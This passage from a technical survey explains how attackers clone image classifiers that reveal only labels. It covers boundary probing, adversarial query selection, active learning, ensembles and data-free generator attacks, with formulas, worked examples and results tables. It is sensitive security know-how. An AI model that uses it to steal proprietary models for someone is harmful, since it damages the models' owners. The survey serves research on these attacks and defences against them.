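at a distance of $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, the point (4, 2) has a score of 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary, which it reaches at (2.8, 0.4). For a network, DeepFool treats the boundary as locally flat, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool-based selection runs the calculation on every image the attacker owns and queries those closest to the boundary. The ranking costs no queries, but it uses the clone's boundary, which early in an attack may be far from the victim's.

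CloudLeak, a 2020 attack presented in *CloudLeak DNN Model Extractions From Commercial MLaaS Platform*, sends the altered images themselves. The attacker starts with some images suited to the victim's task and a network that someone else has already trained on other images. An algorithm named FeatureFool pairs each source image $x_s$ with a guide image $x_g$ from another class, then looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimizes

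$$d(x', x_s) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; D(\phi(x'), \phi(x_g)) - D(\phi(x'), \phi(x_s)) + M\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, φ is the output of one of the clone's hidden layers, D measures the distance between these outputs, and λ weights this term against the first. The altered image must be closer to the guide than to its own source by a margin M, which controls how far past the boundary the image goes. The attacker sends the victim the images on which the clone is least confident, then retrains only the clone's last few layers on the victim's answers.

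*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) applies a related method to tables of records, where features such as past purchases have no spatial pattern to exploit. The victim returns only labels. The method randomly alters a few starting records and keeps those on which the clone's probabilities are most evenly spread. It then filters these for variety and for closeness to records on which the clone matches the victim worst. The main aim is membership inference, which is about as accurate on the finished clone as on the victim, with a difference of at most 1%. The whole extraction uses about as many queries as earlier label-only methods need to test 1% of the training records. Because the selection combines several criteria, these results don't show how much the uncertain records contributed.

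### Probing the victim itself

An attacker can also find the victim's boundary without a clone. The attacker starts with one image that the victim labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog", and bisects between them by querying blends of the two.

The earliest attack of this kind on networks, Boundary Attack, then wanders along the boundary in random steps, looking for a point closer to the original cat. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe its search as blind and its use of queries as extremely inefficient. HopSkipJump improves on it by estimating the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. At a boundary point x, it sends N copies with slight random changes $u_i$ and records $s_i = +1$ if the answer is "dog" and −1 if it is "cat". The estimate is the direction of

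$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i u_i$$

This is the same averaging that recovers a linear classifier's weights, applied to a small patch of the boundary. Components in directions other than the normal tend to cancel out. The attacker steps along the normal, returns to the boundary by bisection and repeats.

Most of the expense lies in the canceling. If the boundary is locally flat and the changes are Gaussian noise, the cosine between the estimated and true normals (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is about

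$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / 2N}}$$

This gives the following cosines for two common image sizes:

| Queries for one normal | 32 × 32 color image | 224 × 224 color image |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

Accurately estimating the normal to a CIFAR-10 classifier's decision boundary at a single point takes about 20,000 queries. An attacker could instead use those queries to label 20,000 different photographs, two-fifths as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. Labeling photographs seems like the better use of queries for copying an image classifier.

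Fooling the victim requires much less precision, since any direction that crosses the boundary soon enough will work. Even so, the estimate is poor when the attacker can make only a few queries. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* reports that it is reliable for only a few important pixels, while random fluctuations dominate most of the others.

The theory of copying also uses averages for classifiers whose boundaries aren't flat. A label changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) replaces the label with its average over Gaussian noise around the input, which changes smoothly and has a gradient that a learner can estimate from queries. The paper shows that learning this smoothed classifier instead of the original adds little error as long as the original's boundary doesn't have too much surface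 area.

### How much of the gradient do labels contain?

In a paper first titled *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, Liu and colleagues ask how closely a label-only attack can approach the fast gradient sign method, which requires the victim's weights. That method moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the derivative of the victim's loss with respect to that pixel. An attacker without the weights has to guess d signs, one per pixel.

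Their first theorem covers guessing the gradient's direction at random. With 3,072 features, by their formula, it takes about 15 trillion guesses to have an even chance that one of them reaches a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. This bound is loose, since a normal approximation gives about 46 million if no small group of pixels dominates the gradient. The theorem doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from labels. By the formula for averaging, about 50 labels at a boundary point are enough for an estimate with the same cosine.

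The second theorem concerns RayS, an attack that flips the signs of a whole block of pixels, keeps the change if the boundary gets closer, and then repeats this with smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues prove a minimum agreement between the final signs and the true ones, which depends on how evenly the gradient is spread and how many good blocks the search missed. This guarantee can be weak. If the largest derivative is 20 times the average, the theorem guarantees at best that 52.5% of the signs are right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

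In practice an attack needs only some of the signs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the signs of the largest 20–30% of derivatives were enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time. Their own attack starts from a pattern based on the frequencies present in the image, then flips groups of pixels that follow that pattern. They tested it on ResNet-50, a widely used network for classifying photographs, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel:

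| Queries per image | HopSkipJump | ADBA, a faster version of RayS | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

These rates measure how often the attack fooled the victim, and nobody trained a clone. The advantage is greatest at small query budgets, where the starting pattern matters most. The attacker computes that pattern without querying the victim, and it reached the boundary after an average change of 0.078 per pixel, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. Much of the early success therefore seems to come from a weakness that image classifiers share, rather than from what the labels revealed about this one.

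Liu and colleagues also found that in convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, the signs of the strongest 2% of derivatives change almost from one pixel to the next. Isolating one such pixel by repeated halving takes 16 or 17 steps on a large photograph. An attacker can skip most of these steps if the goal is to fool the victim, but not if it is to recover the full local shape of the victim's boundary.

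### From boundary points to weights

One line of work does use probing to copy the victim, and it succeeds by exploiting the exact form of ReLU networks. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends. Earlier attacks that could read the logits looked for inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that an ordinary boundary point doesn't reveal any neuron's state. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, get around this by looking for the bends:

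1. Find a boundary point by bisection and follow the flat piece it lies on until the surface changes direction. At that bend, some neuron is switching.
2. Collect many bends and group those that belong to the same neuron.
3. Solve for that neuron's weights, up to scale and sign.
4. Work out the sign, meaning on which side of the bend the neuron is active, and move on to the next layer.

They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. But Ito and colleagues point out that in the tests on trained networks, the sign step read the victim's internal state directly instead of using queries. Their own method usually needs no further queries, because it compares the directions of the two flat pieces at each bend, which the attacker already knows from step 3. With 50 bends per neuron, it recovered 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a digit classifier,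 excluding neurons that never switch.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping in step 2 by several orders of magnitude and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The attacker still has to query the victim to find the bends, and Ito and colleagues report that this takes far more computation than their sign step.

### Do boundary points make a better clone?

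CloudLeak's tests provide the most direct comparison, because they set adversarial examples against ordinary images from a related domain at equal budgets. The victim in this case was a traffic-sign classifier on a commercial service, with an accuracy of 77.93%:

| Queries | Clone's accuracy, random images | Clone's accuracy, FeatureFool images |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 10.21% | 15.96% |
| 1,290 | 45.30% | 66.91% |
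| 2,150 | 70.03% | 76.05% |

The clone trained with boundary images led by 22 percentage points in the middle of the attack and by 6 at the end, when both clones were approaching the victim's accuracy. On a flower classifier, the lead was still 9 points after 2,550 queries. This is good evidence that boundary images save queries when the budget is small. It is weaker evidence about label-only attacks, because CloudLeak's attacker may also receive confidence scores. The attacker also started with a pretrained network and suitable images.

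The evidence for Jacobian-based augmentation is weaker. The accuracy of the MetaMind clone rose from 24.86% to 81.20% over six rounds, but each round trained the clone for ten passes over a set twice as large as the last, so part of the rise may reflect longer training. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as queries, and the clone failed to learn from it, but they didn't compare the augmented digits with an equal number of real ones. The CloudLeak slides list Papernot's attack at about 7,000 queries with low accuracy, and three other attacks at 66,000 to 111,000 queries with high accuracy.

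*D-ADD* (2025) likewise describes clones from Jacobian-style attacks as much less accurate than others, and attributes this to the attacks' aim of approximating the boundary instead of copying the victim's function. That can't be the whole explanation, because a clone that matched the boundary everywhere, with the right label on each side, would label every input correctly. A likelier cause is that these attacks explore only the boundary near their 100 or so starting images. *D-ADD* calls querying with real images a strong baseline when they resemble the victim's training data, and such images cover much more of the range of inputs that customers would send. An attacker who has plenty of them probably gains more from varied queries than from locating the boundary precisely, at least until the clone is good enough that most of its remaining errors are near the boundary.

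## Which real images are worth a query?

An attacker can download millions of photographs but has to pay the victim for each label. In most experiments, the attacker draws images from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ignores its labels. A budget of 30,000 queries covers 2.5% of the collection.

### Sending everything

The simplest attack does not select its images. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) sent their victim models about 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and a similar collection, COCO, then trained clones on the photographs using only the returned labels. Victims and clones shared the VGG-16 architecture and started from weights pretrained on other images.

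| Task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 83.0% |
| Objects and animals | 9 | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Crosswalks in satellite images | 2 | 95.8% | 95.0% |

The researchers describe the photographs as unrelated to the victims' tasks, but that is doubtful for the second task, because ImageNet and COCO contain many cats, dogs and trucks, which are among its classes. Facial expression recognition is a fairer test, and the clone lost almost 6 percentage points on it. Further training on a small set of face photographs, also labeled by the victim, raised it to 87.4%.

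Few services would let a customer send millions of queries cheaply and unnoticed. But someone who owns a product with a built-in classifier, such as a robot, can query it without limit, as the 2021 version of *Copycat CNN* points out, so choosing images carefully hardly matters for that attacker.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) apply the same idea with a limited number of queries. Their basic attack draws random photographs from the pool and trains the clone on the victim's probabilities. They note that random selection may waste queries, for instance by sending a bird classifier too many photographs of dogs.

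### Why labels on unrelated images help

A classifier trained only on cats and trucks has to label every image as one or the other, even a leopard or a bus. If it labels leopards "cat" and buses "truck", the clone can learn to associate fur with one class and wheels with the other, and then use this to classify cats and trucks that weren't in its training data. Correia-Silva and colleagues argue similarly that the space of inputs a network divides into classes is much larger than the part its training examples occupy.

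This works only if the victim's answers vary. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100,000 images of random noise, and the clone's fidelity was 10.62%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The victim had labeled most of the noise "frog", so the clone saw hardly any examples of some other classes. With the same number of ImageNet photographs, fidelity was 81.57%. A less varied pool of real photographs also did worse than ImageNet.

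Even a huge pool of images can yield very few examples of a class. When Correia-Silva and colleagues sent their 3.4 million photographs to Microsoft's emotion-recognition service, it labeled fewer than 60 as "contempt", and they dropped that class from the clone.

Classifiers that make fine distinctions are also harder to copy. Orekondy and colleagues found that ImageNet includes 42% of the classes in Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of mostly everyday objects, and 1% of those in CUBS-200, which has 200 bird species. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that Knockoff Nets, limited to 30,000 labels, reached a fidelity of 57.64% on Caltech-256 and 30.01% on CUBS-200, although the two victims were about equally accurate. The bird species missing from ImageNet probably explain part of that gap, but telling 200 bird species apart is also harder to learn from any set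 of labels.

### Ranking the pool

Pal and colleagues replaced the random draw with active learning. Their attacker uses a tenth of the query budget on random photographs, reserves a fifth for checking the clone, and uses the rest over ten rounds. In each round, the attacker retrains the clone from scratch, runs it on the photographs not yet sent, which uses no queries, and sends the ones that a selection rule ranks highest.

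Write $c_k(x)$ for the clone's probability for class k and $\mathbf{c}(x)$ for the list of all these probabilities. The main rules are:

- Uncertainty: send the photographs with the highest entropy, $H(x) = -\sum_k c_k(x)\log_2 c_k(x)$. A common variant uses the smallest margin, the gap between the clone's two highest probabilities.
- Coverage (k-center): send the photograph whose probabilities differ most from those of every photograph already sent, add it to the sent set S, and repeat. The choice from the unsent set U is $x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \min_{s \in S} \lVert \mathbf{c}(x) - \mathbf{c}(s) \rVert^2$.
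- Boundary distance: send the photographs with the smallest $\alpha(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the altered image that DeepFool finds just across the clone's boundary.
- Combination: shortlist the ρ photographs closest to the boundary, then apply k-center to the shortlist.

Pal and colleagues combined boundary distance with coverage because choosing photographs by boundary distance alone may yield many near-duplicates, while choosing them by coverage alone may yield photographs that do little to improve the clone.

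Suppose the victim separates cats from dogs, and the attacker can afford two queries this round. Two photographs have already gone to the victim, and the clone now gives them "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10. Five remain:

| Photograph | Clone's "cat" probability | Entropy (bits) | Distance to nearest sent photograph | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a fox | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.353 | 0.05 |
| B, almost the same fox | 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.320 | 0.03 |
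| C, a rabbit | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| D, a bear | 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.080 | 0.12 |
| E, a lynx | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

Uncertainty picks both foxes. K-center starts with fox A, which reduces fox B's distance to 0.002, so it picks the bear next, at 0.080. Boundary distance picks fox B and the rabbit. With ρ = 3, the combination shortlists the foxes and the rabbit, then sends fox A and the rabbit.

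If the victim answers "dog" for the fox and "cat" for the rabbit, the clone's losses on these answers are 0.73 and 0.36, and retraining reduces them. The retrained clone will probably also call the other fox "dog", which saves a query.

None of the rules selects the lynx photograph for a query, because the clone already classifies it with high confidence. If the victim would label it "dog", the clone's loss on it would be 3.9, and it would be the most useful photograph in the pool. Rules based on the clone's uncertainty can't find images that it misclassifies with high confidence.

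### How much does selection save?

Pal and colleagues tested the rules on small convolutional networks, with clones of the same architecture and only labels as answers. The fidelities below include results for Fashion-MNIST from an earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019):

| Victim's data | Random, 10,000 queries | Combination, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Combination, 30,000 |
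|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% |

On Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 selected photographs gave higher fidelity than 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10, selection made little difference, and tripling the budget raised fidelity by 13 points even with random photographs. Small differences in these results mean little, since the combination's fidelity on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries.

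Wang and colleagues later ran the same rules against ResNet-34, a larger network, with the full ImageNet pool and 30,000 labels. Their fidelities are much less favorable to the combination:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 75.32% | 85.00% | 57.64% | 30.01% |
| Entropy | 75.26% | 90.47% | 56.28% | 32.05% |
| K-center | 75.71% | 81.45% | 61.19% | 37.68% |
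| Boundary distance | 76.72% | 84.79% | 46.92% | 20.31% |
| Combination | 74.97% | 81.40% | 55.70% | 26.60% |

The combination did worse than Knockoff Nets on all four victims. K-center helped most where there were hundreds of classes, probably because a random draw can easily leave some classes with very few examples. No rule was best on every victim, and an attacker can't tell in advance which one suits a given victim.

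### Looking for the clone's mistakes

Orekondy and colleagues also proposed an adaptive attack that could find the lynx. It sorts the pool into categories, such as kinds of animal, and learns which to sample. After each answer it computes a reward, and if the reward is above the recent average, it becomes more likely to draw the next photograph from that category. The reward can combine the victim's confidence, the variety of its answers, and the clone's loss.

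Hard labels remove part of this signal because they make the confidence reward the same for every photograph. The loss reward still works, because $-\log c_{v(x)}(x)$ is large whenever the clone gives the victim's label a low probability. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets with a loss-based reward as one of its two test attacks. Pal and colleagues object that the adaptive attack needs a pool with good category labels, which photographs scraped from the web may lack.

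*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) is a label-only attack that selects photographs by uncertainty, variety and likely mistakes. In each round, it keeps the photographs for which the clone's predictions have the highest entropy, then a varied subset of those, then the ones on which the clone and victim are likely to disagree most. It has to estimate this disagreement because the victim hasn't labeled the photographs yet.

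The choice of entropy and disagreement follows from a bound on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For queries Q, Karmakar and Basu prove that the divergence between the victim's and the best clone's joint distributions of inputs and answers is at most

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(v(Q), c_\omega(Q))\big] - H(c_\omega(Q))$$

where ω stands for the clone's weights, L is the loss and H is the entropy of the clone's answers. The bound gets smaller as the loss falls and the entropy rises.

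Marich used about 1,000 to 8,500 queries to produce clones with roughly 60–95% of their victims' accuracy. The victims ranged from logistic regression to ResNet and the text model BERT, and in one test the attacker used ImageNet photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 ResNet into a simpler network. These query counts are low, but a clone with only 60% of its victim's accuracy would be of little use as a replacement. Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with entropy, margin and k-center selection but left out ActiveThief, saying that it needs the victim's probabilities. However, Pal and colleagues' main experiments with ActiveThief used only labels.

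### Getting a second label from the same photograph

Wang and colleagues try to extract more from photographs the attacker has already sent. In one of their examples, a bird classifier gave an ImageNet photograph a 13.6% probability of being Anna's hummingbird and an 11.7% probability of being a common yellowthroat. The attacker sees only the hummingbird label. If the attacker covers the part that looks like a hummingbird and sends the picture again, the victim model may return "yellowthroat" instead.

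1. Use Grad-CAM, a method for mapping which parts of an image contribute most to a network's output, to see where the clone finds its evidence for its top class.
2. Make N copies of the photograph, $\psi_1(x), \dots, \psi_N(x)$, each with a rectangle of random pixels placed mostly where that evidence is strong.
3. Keep the copy that most reduces the clone's probability for the victim's original label, $\arg\min_i c_{v(x)}(\psi_i(x))$.
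4. From all the photographs treated this way, send those on which the clone is now most confident, and train on both the original and the erased versions.

If erasing the part of the picture that the clone relies on changes the victim's label, the attacker has learned about a second class. If the label stays the same, the clone was probably relying on the wrong part, and training on both the original and the erased copy helps correct that. Each erased copy uses up a query.

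The method also addresses overfitting, in which the clone memorizes its labels instead of learning a rule that works on new images. The attacker takes photographs it hasn't sent as queries and makes several copies of each, with random patches erased. It then averages the clone's probabilities over the copies and uses the average as an extra soft label, which requires no further queries.

With 30,000 queries and otherwise random selection, fidelity was 82.14% on CIFAR-10, 92.33% on SVHN, 63.61% on Caltech-256 and 39.07% on CUBS-200, higher than with any rule in the previous table. Adding k-center raised CUBS-200 fidelity to 48.46% but slightly lowered CIFAR-10 fidelity.

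Erasing seems to account for most of the gain. Without it, the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy fell from 80.47% to 76.12%. Without the averaged soft labels, it fell only to 79.02%. Doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then raised it to 80.09%, so an attacker could get most of the benefit of the soft labels by changing that one setting.

In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) train the clone on signed distances instead of labels. A signed distance records how far an input is from the decision boundary and on which side, so the clone fits a quantity that changes smoothly rather than one that jumps. The method gets more information from each image, but an attacker who sees only labels needs further queries to work out each distance.

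### Letting several clones vote

A single clone is a poor judge of what it doesn't know, especially early on. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*, train five networks of different designs on the same labels and send the photographs on which they disagree. If $n_k$ of the five choose class k, the disagreement is

$$-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{5} \log_2 \frac{n_k}{5}$$

which is 0 when all five agree and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. An alternative rule averages the networks' probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. Once the budget runs out, the attacker can also train the networks on unsent photographs that all five label confidently and identically.

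The victims were ResNet-34 networks, the pool was ImageNet, and the budget was 30,000 labels. The table gives accuracy, with the best variant of the method for each victim:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 92.18% | 61.38% | 78.43% | 77.11% |
| Random selection | 75.64% | 43.0% | 59.01% | 33.78% |
| Five networks voting | 83.06% | 50.09% | 68.21% | 45.85% |
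| The ensemble's ResNet-34 alone | 74.21% | 43.77% | 59.37% | 36.29% |
| The ensemble's best single network | 87.61% | 50.33% | 65.75% | 36.64% |

The vote beat random selection by 7 to 12 points, but most of that advantage seems to come from using stronger networks and combining their answers rather than from better photographs. The ensemble's ResNet-34, trained on the selected photographs, did about as well as the random-selection clone, which appears to have had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, another of the networks, EfficientNet, was more accurate alone than all five together. All five were also pretrained on ImageNet. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Knockoff Nets likewise works well across different architectures, provided that victim and clone both start from pretrained networks.

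The ranking reverses for adversarial examples. Those made on the ensemble's ResNet-34 fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 97.64% of the time, compared with 54.81% for those made on EfficientNet, the most accurate clone. Papernot and colleagues found that the clone's architecture mattered little, but they allowed changes to the images about ten times as large. With small changes, whether the clone shares the victim's architecture may matter more than how accurate it is.

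### Mixing in a few relevant images

An attacker who can't find thousands of suitable photographs may still find one or two per class. *Few-Shot Copycat* (Leão, Correia da Silva and colleagues, 2024) blends these into unrelated photographs. The blends contain some of the visual patterns that the victim uses to classify images, so they should receive labels that unrelated photographs rarely get.

In a dissertation that extends this work, Leao (2026) reports that one image per class was enough to beat the baselines using only hard labels. With ten per class, average extraction performance rose from 85.5% to 92.8%, and the attack needed at most a sixth as much data. If these percentages follow the original Copycat measure, they are the clone's accuracy as a share of the victim's. But the attacker needs to know what each class means in order to find an example of it, which the original Copycat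 attack didn't require.

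## How can a clone be trained without any real data?

An attacker without even a few relevant photographs can query the victim with random noise, which can work fairly well for an easy task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a clone trained only on a victim's outputs for noise reached 84.1% accuracy on SVHN house numbers, compared with the victim's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on noise did no better than guessing. Attackers usually address this by training a generator during the attack to produce images that are more useful than noise for training the clone.

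### A generator trained against the clone

Two attacks published in 2021 set the pattern: DFME, the method of *Data-Free Model Extraction*, and MAZE, which Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed independently. In both, the generator and the clone start with random weights, and the attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Feed random numbers z into the generator G, and adjust its weights so that the clone and the victim disagree more on the resulting images.
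2. Generate new images, send them to the victim, and adjust the clone's weights so that it disagrees less.

If $\mathbf{v}(x)$ and $\mathbf{c}(x)$ are the victim's and the clone's scores for all classes and L measures the gap between them, the attacker is trying to solve

$$\min_{\text{clone}}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(\mathbf{v}(G(z)),\,\mathbf{c}(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Once the clone matches the victim on one kind of image, that kind is no longer useful for training, so the generator is pushed toward another. The images don't need to look like anything, and those that DFME produced late in its attack on CIFAR-10 looked nothing like the victim's training photographs. MAZE also retrains the clone on earlier images and the victim's stored answers, so that the clone keeps matching the victim on them. This takes no extra queries and raised the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

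### Estimating a hidden gradient

Training the clone only takes the victim's answers. Training the generator also requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the generator's weights $\theta_G$ change, and that depends on the inside of the victim. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the last factor exactly. The other factor is the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the image, which has 3,072 values for CIFAR-10, whereas a generator can have millions of weights. Both attacks therefore estimate the gradient at the image, using forward differences:

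$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here d is the number of values in the image, each $u_i$ is a random vector of length 1, and ε is a small step, 0.001 in both attacks. Researchers call this zeroth-order estimation because it uses the function's values but not its derivatives.

Each estimate takes m + 1 queries, one for the image and one for each shifted copy. With batches of B images, $N_G$ generator updates and $N_C$ clone updates per round, a round takes

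$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1)+N_C\big)$$

queries. MAZE uses B = 128, $N_G$ = 1, $N_C$ = 5 and m = 10, so a round takes 2,048 queries, of which 1,408 only serve to train the generator. Its budget of 30 million queries pays for about 14,600 rounds.

DFME uses only m = 1, which leaves five of every seven queries for the clone. A single random direction has an average cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. But the estimate always points in a direction that increases disagreement, and over many rounds that is enough. DFME reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries with m = 1, and after 20 million with m = 10. When the researchers reversed the direction half the time, the clone never got above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues also found that precision matters little, since giving MAZE the victim's true gradients raised the clone's accuracy by only 3.8% on average.

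With access to the victim's probabilities, DFME's CIFAR-10 clone reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries, and MAZE's reached 89.85% after 30 million. Other teams have had trouble repeating these results. The DFME paper reports only 45.6% for its own version of MAZE, and *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports 59.09% for DFME with 30 million queries. The published query counts also leave out any queries an attacker would need to find settings that work.

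### Why labels break the estimate

Suppose the victim gives a generated image a 0.700 probability of being a cat. The attacker shifts the image by 0.01 in some direction, and the probability rises to 0.703. That is a slope of 0.3, so the attacker knows which way the victim's answer is moving. A label-only service returns "cat" both times. Writing that answer as a probability of 1 for "cat" gives very different slopes:

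| What the victim returns | Before the step | After the step | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.3 |
| Label, no change | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Label, changed to "dog" | 1 | 0 | −100 |

The slope is either zero or enormous, and neither value reflects how the victim's confidence is changing. Nearly all the slopes will be zero, because a step of 0.001 in a random direction moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.000014 closer to or farther from the boundary. The label changes only if the image was already almost on the boundary. Longer steps cross the boundary more often, but then the attacker is again probing the victim's boundary point by point, which takes far too many queries.

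The game partly continues because the attacker can still compute gradients through the clone's half of the disagreement. Beetham and colleagues ran DFME on labels alone with its best-performing loss function, and the clone reached 68.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 6.91% on CIFAR-100.

### Rebuilding probabilities from distances

One way around the problem is to reconstruct the missing probabilities. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, does this in the method ZSDB3KD, on the assumption that an image close to the boundary with another class should get a high probability for that class. For an image x that the victim puts in class m, the attacker treats every other class n as follows:

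1. Bisect between x and images that the victim puts in class n, to find points on the boundary.
2. Estimate the boundary's normal at each point, as HopSkipJump does, and use it to slide toward the boundary point nearest to x.
3. Record the distance $r_n$ from x to the nearest point found.

The distances then become raw scores:

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2}\;\;(n \neq m), \qquad a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{n \neq m}\frac{1}{r_n}$$

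Dividing the scores by 0.3 and applying softmax gives the soft label. If a husky photograph lies 2 units from the boundary with "wolf", 5 from "cat" and 10 from "truck", the soft label is 78% husky, 16% wolf, 3% cat and 2% truck. Halving every distance would change these to 55%, 25%, 11% and 9%. The percentages preserve the information that this husky is more like a wolf than a truck, but they aren't the victim's own probabilities, which labels can't reveal.

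The attacker still needs images for the victim to label. Wang assumes that real training images lie farther from the decision boundary than noise does, so the method starts with noise and repeatedly pushes each image away from the nearest boundary point. When the victim has been trained on handwritten digits, recognizable digits gradually appear in the images.

On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 59.46% accuracy, compared with 79.30% for the victim, a fairly small network. Wang also trained the same kind of clone on the real training set, using its true labels and the rebuilt probabilities. That clone reached 78.30%, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the images rather than the rebuilt probabilities.

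The method is too expensive to be a practical attack. Sanyal and colleagues estimate that it needs about 4 billion queries, or 50,000 for each of the 80,000 images that Wang generated. At Google's 2016 price, copying this one small network would cost at least $2 million.

### Using the clone's gradients instead

Sanyal and colleagues train the generator using the clone's gradients, which the attacker can compute exactly, instead of estimating the victim's. The clone's gradients become a reasonable substitute as the clone comes to resemble the victim. The attack, DFMS-HL (HL stands for "hard label"), therefore uses no queries to train the generator, and every query labels an image that the clone trains on.

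1. Collect proxy images, or draw some, and train a generator to imitate them. This gives the generator an image prior, a rough idea of what pictures look like.
2. Send the victim a mixture of proxy and generated images, about 50,000 in all, and train a first clone on the labels.
3. Keep this clone fixed and train the generator further, so that its images cover all the classes evenly.
4. Train a new clone from scratch on another 50,000 or so labeled images from the improved generator.
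5. Alternate until the query budget runs out. Update the generator once with the clone fixed, then send the victim a new batch of images and update the clone once on the labels.

Two losses guide the generator. The adversarial loss, which has nothing to do with adversarial examples, involves a third network called the discriminator. The discriminator D outputs the probability that an image comes from the proxy set rather than from the generator, and the attacker trains the two networks against each other:

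$$\min_G \max_D \;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where x is a proxy image. This keeps the generated images similar to the proxies.

The class-diversity loss keeps the generator from producing images of only a few classes. For a batch of N images and K classes, it is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_j(x_i)$$

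where $\alpha_j$ is the clone's average probability for class j. This is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when all classes are equally common. With ten classes, a perfectly balanced batch has a loss of −2.30. If the clone gives one class 91% on average and the others 1% each, the loss is −0.50, and training pushes the generator toward the neglected classes. The loss depends only on averages, however. Half clear cats and half clear dogs score the same as a batch in which every image is equally likely to be either.

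The generator minimizes its part of the adversarial loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{div}}$, with λ set to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. In one test on CIFAR-10, the choice of λ made little difference, with values from 100 to 1,000 giving accuracies between 69.1% and 69.7%.

The query count is simple to work out. If $n_C$ is the number of queries for each of the two preliminary clones, $N_P$ the number of proxy images and E the number of passes in step 5, the total is

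$$2\,n_C + E \cdot N_P$$

With $n_C$ and $N_P$ both at 50,000, 150 passes take 7.6 million queries.

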